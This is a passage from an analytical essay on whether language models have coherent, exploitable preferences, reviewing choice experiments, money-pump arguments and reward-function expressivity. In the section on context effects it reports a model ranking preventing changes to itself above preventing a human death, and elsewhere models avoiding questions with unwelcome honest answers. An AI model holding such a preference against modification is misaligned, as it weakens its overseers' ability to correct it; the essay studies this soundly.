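Mazeika and colleagues used a proxy for completeness, based on how confidently a model chooses on average and how consistently it chooses across different framings of the same comparison. Larger models were more decisive. But an agent with complete preferences can be indecisive, because completeness allows indifference. An agent could also be decisive without any ranking, for instance if it tossed a coin once for each pair and stuck to the result. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive choices might be arranged at random. The low rate of cycles makes that very unlikely, but a forced choice still can't distinguish indifference from having no ranking, as in the example of law and music.

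Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between all outcomes, because it scores 50% on every pair. If larger models have less of this position bias, they will score as more decisive even if their preferences are no more complete than those of smaller models.

Other proxies for completeness have similar weaknesses. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and scores decisiveness from 0 to 1. A model that is ambivalent about everything scores 0, even if its preferences are complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a completeness index as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. This index mostly measures whether the model follows instructions.

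### Making one option better

A better test is to change one of the outcomes slightly and ask again. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from Mazeika's list. For each outcome they built a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. Another language model checked that the steps were in a sensible order, and 100 ladders passed.

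The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, ten times in each order. For each ladder and each fixed statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates. Suppose a model takes a decent generator over a bicycle and an excellent generator over a decent one. If it then takes the bicycle over the excellent generator, its choices form a cycle. A curve therefore passed only if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. These are the pass rates for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on, where reasoning means writing out a chain of thought before answering:

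| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model here except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Model size was a poor predictor of coherence. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may become more coherent when developers train them on the output of larger ones, but didn't test this.

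When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time, so they didn't fail because they disagreed about which step was better. The test is harsh because one small dip anywhere fails the whole curve. If each of the six steps had a 92% chance of going the right way, independently of the others, about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the 59.5% average across all 16 model configurations. I read the result as showing that small reversals are common, not that the models choose haphazardly. For about 95% of ladders, a step's position still helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

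Ladders could also serve as a small-improvement test. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the better of two steps more than 98% of the time, but the steps' average win rate against the outside statements hardly rose along the ladder. Incomparable outcomes would produce this pattern, but so would outcomes so far apart that no step on the ladder could change the answer, and Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to look only at pairs where the model picks each outcome about half the time, and check that its choices don't simply depend on the order of the options.

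### One ranking or several

We would expect some inconsistency from any noisy chooser. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain all the inconsistency in language models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, to compare every pair of items within each of four sets of 50. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

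The researchers measured how far each model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of the three standards for choices that vary. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices in which the chance of picking one item over another depended only on how far apart the two stood in a single ranking. The models' real shortfall was nearly always larger than the simulated ones, and it stayed larger when the researchers looked at a single wording and a single order of presentation. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

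Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and draws one of them before each answer. The chance of choosing i over j is then

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−[θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ]))]

where πₖ is the probability of drawing ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking, and αₖ is the share of answers that are mere coin tosses. This is Condorcet's paradox inside one model. The fitted number of rankings ran from one to nearly five, depending on the model and the task. In most cases the mixture predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

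Having more than one ranking doesn't necessarily mean that a model has rival value systems, which is how Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings for the moral dilemmas. More than one ranking was also needed to fit several models' answers about city populations, where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Multiple rankings also leave some of the intransitivity unexplained. OLMo 3 7B had one of the larger shortfalls on half-lives, yet the fit found only one ranking there. Gemma 4 31B had a smaller shortfall on the moral dilemmas, and the fit again found only one ranking.

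*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that language models have coherent preferences. The researchers asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. They asked about all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking many times, so sampling error can't explain inconsistent choices.

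In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking agreed with the more probable answer for every pair. Coin tosses would do this in about one set in 400, so the answers clearly have structure. But in only 8 sets did the model follow its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of transitive rankings. This last test is a stronger version of the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and his co-authors applied to people, and the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues propose should pass it. The models and questions differ, so the result doesn't refute their account, but it suggests that having several rankings explains at most part of the models' behaviour.

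### Changing the order, the wording or the purpose

In Wasson's experiment, swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or changed how the model violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case with the model Grok, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second mildest. A model with a position bias can appear to have a perfect ranking without comparing the options at all. If A always comes before B and C, and B before C, a model that always picks the first option ranks them A, B, C. Reversing the order within every pair changes the ranking to C, B, A.

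A model's choices can stay the same when the options are reordered and still not be sensible. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its choice held steady when the options changed places. The researchers then gave it a deadline of between one and five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The model now chose the money that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompts. The split was nearly even because the model was choosing largely by the options' position, not because it was torn between them. Of the 29 other models tested, only frontier models such as the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

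None of this directly tests whether preferences are stable over time. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve, but they didn't repeat the questions as the payments came closer, so the result doesn't show that the model's choices would change.

Rewording matters less if the question stays the same. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models each make 20,000 comparisons among 200 films. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of the sets of three films they checked were cycles. They also asked four of the larger models which film they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. The correlations between the resulting rankings averaged 0.84 to 0.88. Repeated runs with identical wording correlated at 0.83 to 0.93, so the rewording made little difference.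 When asked instead which film they would recommend to a general audience, the models gave rankings that correlated with the others at only 0.26 to 0.31.

That drop is not obviously incoherent, because a film critic would also answer the two questions differently. It is less clear what should happen when a model faces the same choice while doing different jobs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. They fitted a separate utility scale for each context. The broad order was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In a related experiment with rankings of countries, context changed the choices of one model, Llama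 3.3 70B, far more often than paraphrasing or a different level of randomness did.

Some of the changes across contexts involve preferences that safety researchers worry about. With the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions with the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

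Walasek and Brown probably wouldn't be surprised by such shifts, since they think options can be compared only for a purpose. A script for a video blog is also written in the user's voice, so the model may be predicting what the user would say. Trhlik and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. We could ask a person what she would choose when writing for nobody, but I see no good reason to treat the model's answers without a task as its own opinion and its other answers as performances. The answers without a task were among the most distinctive of the five conditions, and the reasoning in them read like a formal essay.

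### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether language models have coherent preferences, mostly because they counted different things.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the 12 sets and repeated their tests. The averaged answers of four of the five models passed the tests for both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four models put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% when A comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for A, though the model's usual choice depends on the order. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over orders. Such an average may describe a real tendency, but a user gets an answer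 to only one ordering of the options.

How consistent a chooser looks depends on which outcomes it compares. Almost any chooser will look consistent about a kayak, a cure for a disease and an asteroid impact, because their values differ so much. For the value learner described earlier, spreading the values out from 3, 2 and 1 to 12, 8 and 4 cuts accidental cycles from about 13% to below 0.1%. Ladder steps and moral wrongs of similar severity are much closer in value, so comparing them reveals inconsistencies that a varied list hides. Trhlik's results show both effects in one experiment, where the order was stable across the whole list but changed often within it.

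Chawla and colleagues assume that every item is equally noisy. Mazeika's fit lets the noise differ between outcomes, which can break strong stochastic transitivity even with a single ranking. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.5 for the others. The fit then predicts A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 74%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 92%. Chawla's test therefore rules out a single ranking with equal noise, but not the version that Mazeika and colleagues used. In a Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so unequal noise can't explain a true majority cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

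Whether the claim about scale holds also depends on the measure. Mazeika's and Wang's teams counted cycles and found fewer in more capable models, whereas Ajayi and colleagues looked for small reversals and found no clear trend. Both findings could easily be true if larger models are more often right when options differ greatly in value but still make mistakes when the options are close.

This matters most for conclusions that rest on precise numbers. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues calculated a different kind of exchange rate, the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes, with "no change" set at zero. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and for a tenth of pairs it was more than about 20 times the smallest.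 Ratios become unstable when a utility is close to zero, which probably accounts for some of the extreme cases. Even so, an exchange rate from a single prompt seems too fragile to report as a fact about the model. It is much safer to report that a model ranks saving a life above receiving money.

### Did reinforcement produce these preferences?

If reinforcement training had produced these rankings, they might be traces of learned values. The most direct check is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after further training. Ajayi and colleagues included one such comparison, in which GLM-4.5 Base passed 10.1% of ladder curves and the further-trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid passed 79.5% without reasoning.

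The gap is large but hard to interpret. The researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the two answers rather than by the answers it produced, and tiny fluctuations in a probability are enough to make a curve fail the test. The base model already responded to the ladders: a smoothly rising curve fitted its win rates about as well as those of the trained version, and position on the ladder helped to predict its choices for 99% of ladders. So the direction of many preferences was probably there before any reinforcement, and later training may have made the answers more consistent. Later training also normally includes imitation of example answers as well as reinforcement, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Bhatia and colleagues followed models through both kinds of training and found that most of the change in the models' stances came from the examples.

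Other evidence suggests that text is a major source of models' preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. In Jee and Shaw's experiment, all eight models preferred critically acclaimed films that few people had seen to box-office hits that critics had ignored. A film's average user rating on IMDb was the best single predictor of its place in the ranking. A developer would have little reason to reward this taste, but a model could learn it from reviews.

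Wang and colleagues argue that many preferences don't follow from training objectives. Models avoided long versions of tedious tasks such as alphabetical sorting, although developers often reward them for doing tedious work. They also preferred questions that invited the sort of thing they write when free to choose what to write. But they favoured questions where an answer could be very helpful and avoided those where it could do harm, and developers train for both. They avoided questions with an unwelcome honest answer even more strongly. This might be a side effect of rewarding answers that people like, but the experiment doesn't trace it to any particular reward.

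Training can change these rankings. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They used only examples, which shows that a model can acquire a ranking without any reward. To find out what reinforcement adds, researchers could save copies of a model just before and just after that stage, give both the same choices, and score them the same way. They would also need a third copy, trained to imitate the highest-scoring answers instead. If the imitation-trained copy and the reinforced copy ended up with the same ranking, it would be hard to argue that reinforcement did more than select which answers the model learned from.

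## Whether incoherent values can be exploited

An agent with cyclic preferences might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It should then be willing to pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it would have what it started with and less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Many writers on AI expect capable agents to become coherent because incoherent ones lose out in this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents to act as if they maximised expected utility.

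### Sixty dollars for the same job

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a university dean in 1955 with three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the more prestigious job pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

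She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She has lost $60 and holds the contract she started with.

To conclude that her preferences are irrational, we need several premises:

- She will pay at least some small sum for anything she strictly prefers.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout, and at each offer she chooses by them among the options still open to her.
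- She knows in advance what the dean will offer. Otherwise we could blame her ignorance.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- Preferences that would force her to do this in any possible situation are irrational, however unlikely the situation is.

Someone could reject the first premise and refuse ever to pay. Gustafsson replies that a strict preference must have some margin, and that the price can be anything the agent cares about. Someone could also object to the last premise because few people ever meet such a dean. He answers that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you face. That seems fair as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't help predict whether a real agent will lose its cyclic preferences.

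### Seeing the trades coming

A candidate who knows about all three offers can work backwards from the last. If she held B then, she would pay to trade it for A, so accepting B at the second offer would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather keep C, having paid only $20, so she makes the first trade and stops. This isn't exploitation, because she has paid $20 for a contract she prefers.

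Foresight doesn't protect her if the dean changes the order. Suppose she holds A, and he makes each of these offers only if she refuses the one before:

| Offer | Price | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the talks and keep A | $20 | A, less $20 | B | Accept |
| Exchange A for B | Free | B | C | Accept |
| Exchange A for C | Free | C | A | Accept |

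The reasoning in the table runs from the bottom up. She would take C at the last offer, so refusing B would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she would rather pay $20 and keep A. She pays immediately, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

Earlier money pumps for agents with foresight assumed that the agent would trust herself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by using a series of choices that ends as soon as the agent makes a choice that backward reasoning recommends. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

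### Sticking to a plan

The candidate could decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then do so. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that the argument works only against agents that ignore their past.

Gustafsson replies that to stick to the plan, the chooser would have to turn down C at the last offer even though she prefers it to A. She could instead change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer prefers C to A. But then she avoids exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument recommends. In an earlier work, *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a chooser who sticks to her plans, but denies that rationality requires her to stick to them.

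The reply is less convincing for machines. An engineer could build an agent that carries out its plans even when it would otherwise prefer something else, and that agent would keep both the contract and the $20. On the judgement account of preference, its preferences might still be cyclic, because it could judge C better than A while refusing to take C.

### Trading between options with no ranking

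The case for completeness needs a different money pump. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to one of them.

She holds the egg, and someone offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album and $1. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less $1, so she may accept again. If she does, she has the egg again but has lost $1.

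Unlike the candidate, she could have stopped without going against any preference. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she won't take the egg less $1, so she keeps the album. Thornley shows that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards from the last one. She also has to remember what she turned down. The same policy would stop the candidate from buying back contract A, but only by making her keep B when she prefers A at that price.

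Gustafsson thinks the lost egg is a sunk cost. Once it is gone, she does nothing wrong by choosing the egg less $1 over the album, so her mistake must have been giving up the egg. She should have been cautious, because the swap could leave her worse off and couldn't lead to anything she preferred to the egg.

He then exploits this caution. She holds the egg again, and each offer comes only if she refuses the one before:

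| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to end the series | Egg, less $1 | Egg less $2, or album | Accepts |
| Pay $2 to end the series | Egg, less $2 | Album | Either |
| Exchange the egg for the album | Album | Egg, or album less $1 | Accepts |
| Exchange the egg and $1 for the album | Album, less $1 | Egg | Either |

At the third offer, refusing could leave her with the album less $1 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept. At the second offer, she doesn't rank the egg less $2 against the album, so she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays $1, although she could have kept the egg for free.

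Thornley's policy blocks this pump as well. After refusing to pay $1 she won't pay $2, and after refusing the free album she won't pay for it. She ends up with the egg or the album and loses nothing. Gustafsson accepts that a rule like this would defeat his argument if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in breaking the rule once the better option is gone. Thornley doesn't need rationality to require it, because he is asking what capable artificial agents will do. On that question he has the better argument, since an agent that can avoid losses without acting against its preferences has good reason to do so.

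### Does avoiding the loss fill the gap?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the idea into a formal choice rule. The agent picks a plan that is acceptable among those still available, and never one that was worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses by following this rule, even when they are uncertain about what will happen, as long as their preferences contain no cycles.

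An agent that follows the rule might still come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could equally well have chosen the water. He also considers offers the agent hadn't foreseen. If they bring no new outcomes, the agent's choices stay as open as before. If they do, he can put a limit on how many of the gaps in its preferences close.

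John Wentworth objected in the comments that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. The disagreement seems to be mainly about which fact matters, rather than how the agent behaves. The choice the mule could have made is relevant to what it prefers, but the direction it took matters more to someone who has to deal with it after it sets off.

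Wentworth and David Lorell have another argument for completeness, based on missed gains. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they imagine choosing pizzas together, where either can veto a swap. Wentworth ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but do not rank anchovy against either of the other toppings.

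Suppose Wentworth and Lorell get ten chances to exchange a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and twenty chances to exchange an anchovy pizza for a pepperoni one. Wentworth vetoes the first kind of swap and Lorell vetoes the second, so nothing changes. They could agree that Wentworth will always drop his veto and Lorell will drop his half the time. On average, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but ten mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, which suits them both.

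Wentworth had argued the opposite in *Why Subagents?* (2019), where such a committee wasted nothing by keeping whatever it had. The new argument shows that a committee can lose by always refusing swaps between options it doesn't rank, but not that every agent with incomplete preferences will lose. If the pair followed Petersen's rule and knew that both swaps were coming, they would never stay with mushroom, since they could reach pepperoni through anchovy. The agreement also depends on roughly shared expectations about the offers, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

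### Paying twice as a date approaches

Gustafsson holds preferences constant in all his examples, so his arguments don't cover the hyperbolic discounter, who prefers 15 units on 12 March to 10 units on 11 March until the earlier date arrives. We can build a pump for her from the values given earlier:

| Date | Exchange | Gain as she sees it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 10 units on 11 March for 15 on 12 March | 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34 | 0.2 |
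| 11 March | 15 units tomorrow for 10 today | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

She ends up with the 10 units she started with and has paid 1.2 units. With foresight she would refuse the first exchange, because she would know she was going to reverse it.

As with the cycle, a different order avoids this problem. Suppose she already holds the 15 units and knows she will be offered the second exchange on 11 March. She expects to accept and end up with 9 units that day, which are worth 0.82 to her on 1 March. The 15 units are worth 1.25, so she would give up as much as 0.43 in value to have the offer cancelled. If she does, she has given up value to keep units she could have kept by refusing the offer.

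It's less clear that she is irrational to pay, because the payment protects her from a choice she expects to make and now disapproves of. People give up money or convenience for similar reasons when they lock away their savings. If she promises herself that she'll say no and keeps the promise, she acts against her preference on 11 March. Thornley's policy would also make her act against her preference in the original pump. Having given up 10 units, she couldn't take 10 less the fee, even though by then she would prefer that to waiting. So reversals can be costly, but we can't tell from the cost which of her two rankings to correct.

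### What survives

The argument against cycles of strict preference, which violate transitivity, still holds. An agent with cyclic preferences that always follows them when choosing among the remaining options will pay for something it could have kept, even with perfect foresight. It can avoid this only by changing its preferences or acting against them.

Full transitivity is harder to defend. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no ranking of A and C, so its preferences are not transitive but don't form a cycle. An exploiter could offer it a choice between A and C, hoping that it takes C and then pays a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. If the agent foresees these trades, it knows that taking C would leave it with A less two cents, so it takes A at the start. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity doesn't apply to this agent because it assumes completeness.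 His arguments against cycles work without that assumption and extend to cycles in which some of the steps are indifference, given further assumptions about how small losses break ties.

The exploitation argument is weaker for completeness. Gustafsson's version is serious if you agree that rejected options should never affect later choices, but it fails as a prediction about capable agents if they can remember what they turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also agrees with Thornley and Petersen on this.

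Thornley's title refers to a stronger claim in writing about AI, that theorems show any agent will pursue strategies worse than others available to it unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. He examined the theorems people cite and found none that shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. Dutch book arguments, which use bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments do connect preferences with losses, but they need premises one can reject, such as the irrelevance of past options.

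### Whether anyone would run the pump

Even a real preference cycle does an agent no harm until someone exploits it. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, control the goods in the cycle and make more from the trades than from an easier method. Lying to the agent or knowing more about the market would often work just as well, and coherent preferences don't protect against either. A company board that votes by majority can have cyclic preferences, as in Condorcet's paradox, and competition hasn't eliminated such boards. Removing every cycle also takes computation and training that developers could use to improve other abilities.

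This suggests a pressure towards coherence that varies with how often the agent meets people who can profit from its mistakes. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a similar pressure.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* warns that if a language model trades for a user and its choices are cyclic, a trading partner could exploit the cycle to take the user's money. In the paper's tests, 12 models choosing between investments were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option to a different position in the menu could change how much a model valued it.

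That still allows a money pump without a cycle in the usual sense. Suppose a model values two assets equally but treats whichever is listed first as worth $3 more. A trader who always lists his own asset first could swap the two back and forth, charging $1 each time, for as long as the model kept accepting. This would not work if the model valued one asset at $5 more than the other, so this kind of loss occurs only in close choices.

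### A learner inside the pump

A temporal-difference learner has no foresight, but it learns from losses. Suppose it holds contract A and is offered the dean's original series of exchanges at $1 each. All three contracts lead to the same later reward, but through luck in earlier training, its learned values rate each exchange 2 higher than keeping the current contract, even after the price. The same kind of error produced the cycle among the three equally good levers.

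Refusing ends the series and has a value of 0. Each payment counts as a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the learning rate is 0.5. After each exchange, the learner updates the exchange's value:

value ← value + 0.5 × [−1 + value of the next position − value]

The value of the next position is the value of the next exchange, or 0 if that is negative, since the learner would then refuse. The series ends after the third exchange, so the next value there is 0. In the first round, the first exchange has an error of −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, so its value falls from 2 to 1.5. The third exchange has an error of −3, so its value falls to 0.5.

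| Round | Value of first exchange | Value of second exchange | Value of third exchange | Paid this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | $3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | $3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | $2 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.25 | $1 |
| 5 | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.25 | $0 |

The loss spreads backwards from the last exchange to earlier ones, much as value spread from the food to the sound that preceded it. The learner stops before the third exchange in round 3 and before the second in round 4, and in round 5 it refuses the first. By then it has paid $9 to learn a policy that a planner could have worked out in advance.

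The learner escapes this series, but whether it becomes coherent elsewhere depends on what its state records. If the state includes the exchanges made so far, "A for C, as the dean's first offer" has a separate entry from the same exchange offered alone. Training lowers the first entry and leaves the second at 2. If the state records only the contract held and the one on offer, the two situations share an entry, so the loss also corrects the learner's choices outside the series. But if the same exchange usually benefits the learner elsewhere, the shared entry may stay positive, and the learner will keep paying the dean.

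A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggested that cycles are harmless if an agent can detect them and stop after one round. The reply was that such an agent has no true cycle, because its internal state has changed even if it holds the same goods. The same applies to the learner with a record of its trades. Someone who sees only the contracts will see it take C for A on one occasion and refuse on another, but its table has a separate entry for each occasion.

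The loss must also count as negative reward. If the designer gave the learner 2 for every exchange it wanted to make, each $1 trade would bring a net reward of 1, and training would teach it to keep trading in a circle forever. If the dean took something that the reward ignores, such as the user's time, no value would fall. *Absolutist AI* (2023) similarly argues that coherence arguments assume reward depends only on outcomes, which isn't true when agents are trained never to break certain rules.

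### How far the pressure reaches

Training in a money pump tends to change only the values that the learner uses there, unless other values share entries with them or the lesson generalises. With ten contracts, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to go through three different ones and return to the start. A learner whose table stores separate values for each series would have to lose money in every series where its initial values favour trading before it learned to refuse them all. After learning to refuse one series, it could still lose money in another that started with a different contract or included a fourth.

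A few money pumps might teach a neural network agent to refuse similar ones, but they might also disturb values that were already right, as in policy churn. An experimenter could find out which happens by training an agent on half of the possible series of offers and testing it on the rest, with new prices and longer gaps between offers. The test would also need to include ordinary exchanges, because an agent that had learned never to trade would pass every money-pump test.

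The pressure also favours accurate forecasts of reward more than coherence itself. The learner's cycle, like the one among the levers, was only a mistake about reward. When two outcomes earn the same reward, training gives the learner no reason to rank them. Suppose a learner earns the same reward for the egg as for the album, and loses 1 if it gives up the egg and then buys it back. It can avoid the loss by learning to keep the album after the first swap. That is Thornley's policy for this one case, and the learner can acquire it without settling which of the two it prefers.

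## Turning human preferences into a reward function

A designer who wants an AI system to follow people's preferences has to turn those preferences into a reward, from which the system learns its values. Sometimes no reward function fits the preferences. More often the designer can fit one, but it measures something other than what she intended.

### What a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which preferences it holds for. They considered preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions are the familiar ones for expected utility: completeness, transitivity,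 independence and continuity.

These four conditions already guarantee a utility u for every history, and it is easy to turn u into a reward by giving the agent the change in u at each step. But calculating this reward may require a complete memory of everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learners normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

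Suppose A and B are two possible futures, and t is a step that comes before either of them. The condition is that putting t first multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If A has a utility of 10, B has 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, the gap shrinks from 6 to 3. We can also put this in terms of gambles, without mentioning utilities. A 2/3 chance of "t then A", and otherwise B, must be exactly as good as a 2/3 chance of "t then B", and otherwise A. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward r satisfies

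u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The discount is therefore part of what the agent or designer prefers, and changing it to make training easier can change the goal.

The discount can also differ from step to step. Silviu Pitis argued for this in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, on the grounds that a fixed discount can't capture every preference that seems rational. If one step is a minute's walk and another is a year at sea, the gap of 6 could reasonably shrink to 5.9 after the walk and to 3 after the voyage, which a single factor can't produce. A factor of 0 means that nothing after the step counts, which suits the last move of a game.

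*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues) describes a task that no Markov reward captures. A robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. Its state is its position. Suppose always going north and always going east both earn the most reward possible, wherever the robot starts. Then north and east are both best moves in every square, so a robot that zigzags between them earns just as much, although it fails the task.

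Bowling and colleagues trace failures like this to the fifth condition, because whether a move is good depends on what the robot does elsewhere. Adding the robot's last direction to its state would solve the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable Markov reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. But the designer has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

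Goals with a limit on average risk violate independence. In a case adapted from Bowling and colleagues, a taxi's fast route earns 1 and has a safety score of −1, while its slow route earns 0 and has a safety score of 1. The owner wants the highest earnings that keep the average safety score at 0 or above, so she prefers the slow route. If a half chance of the slow route is mixed into both options, the slow option stays the same, but the fast option becomes an even chance of either route. It now earns 0.5 on average with an average safety score of 0, so she prefers it. No reward function fits her goal, because mixing the same route into both options reverses her preference.

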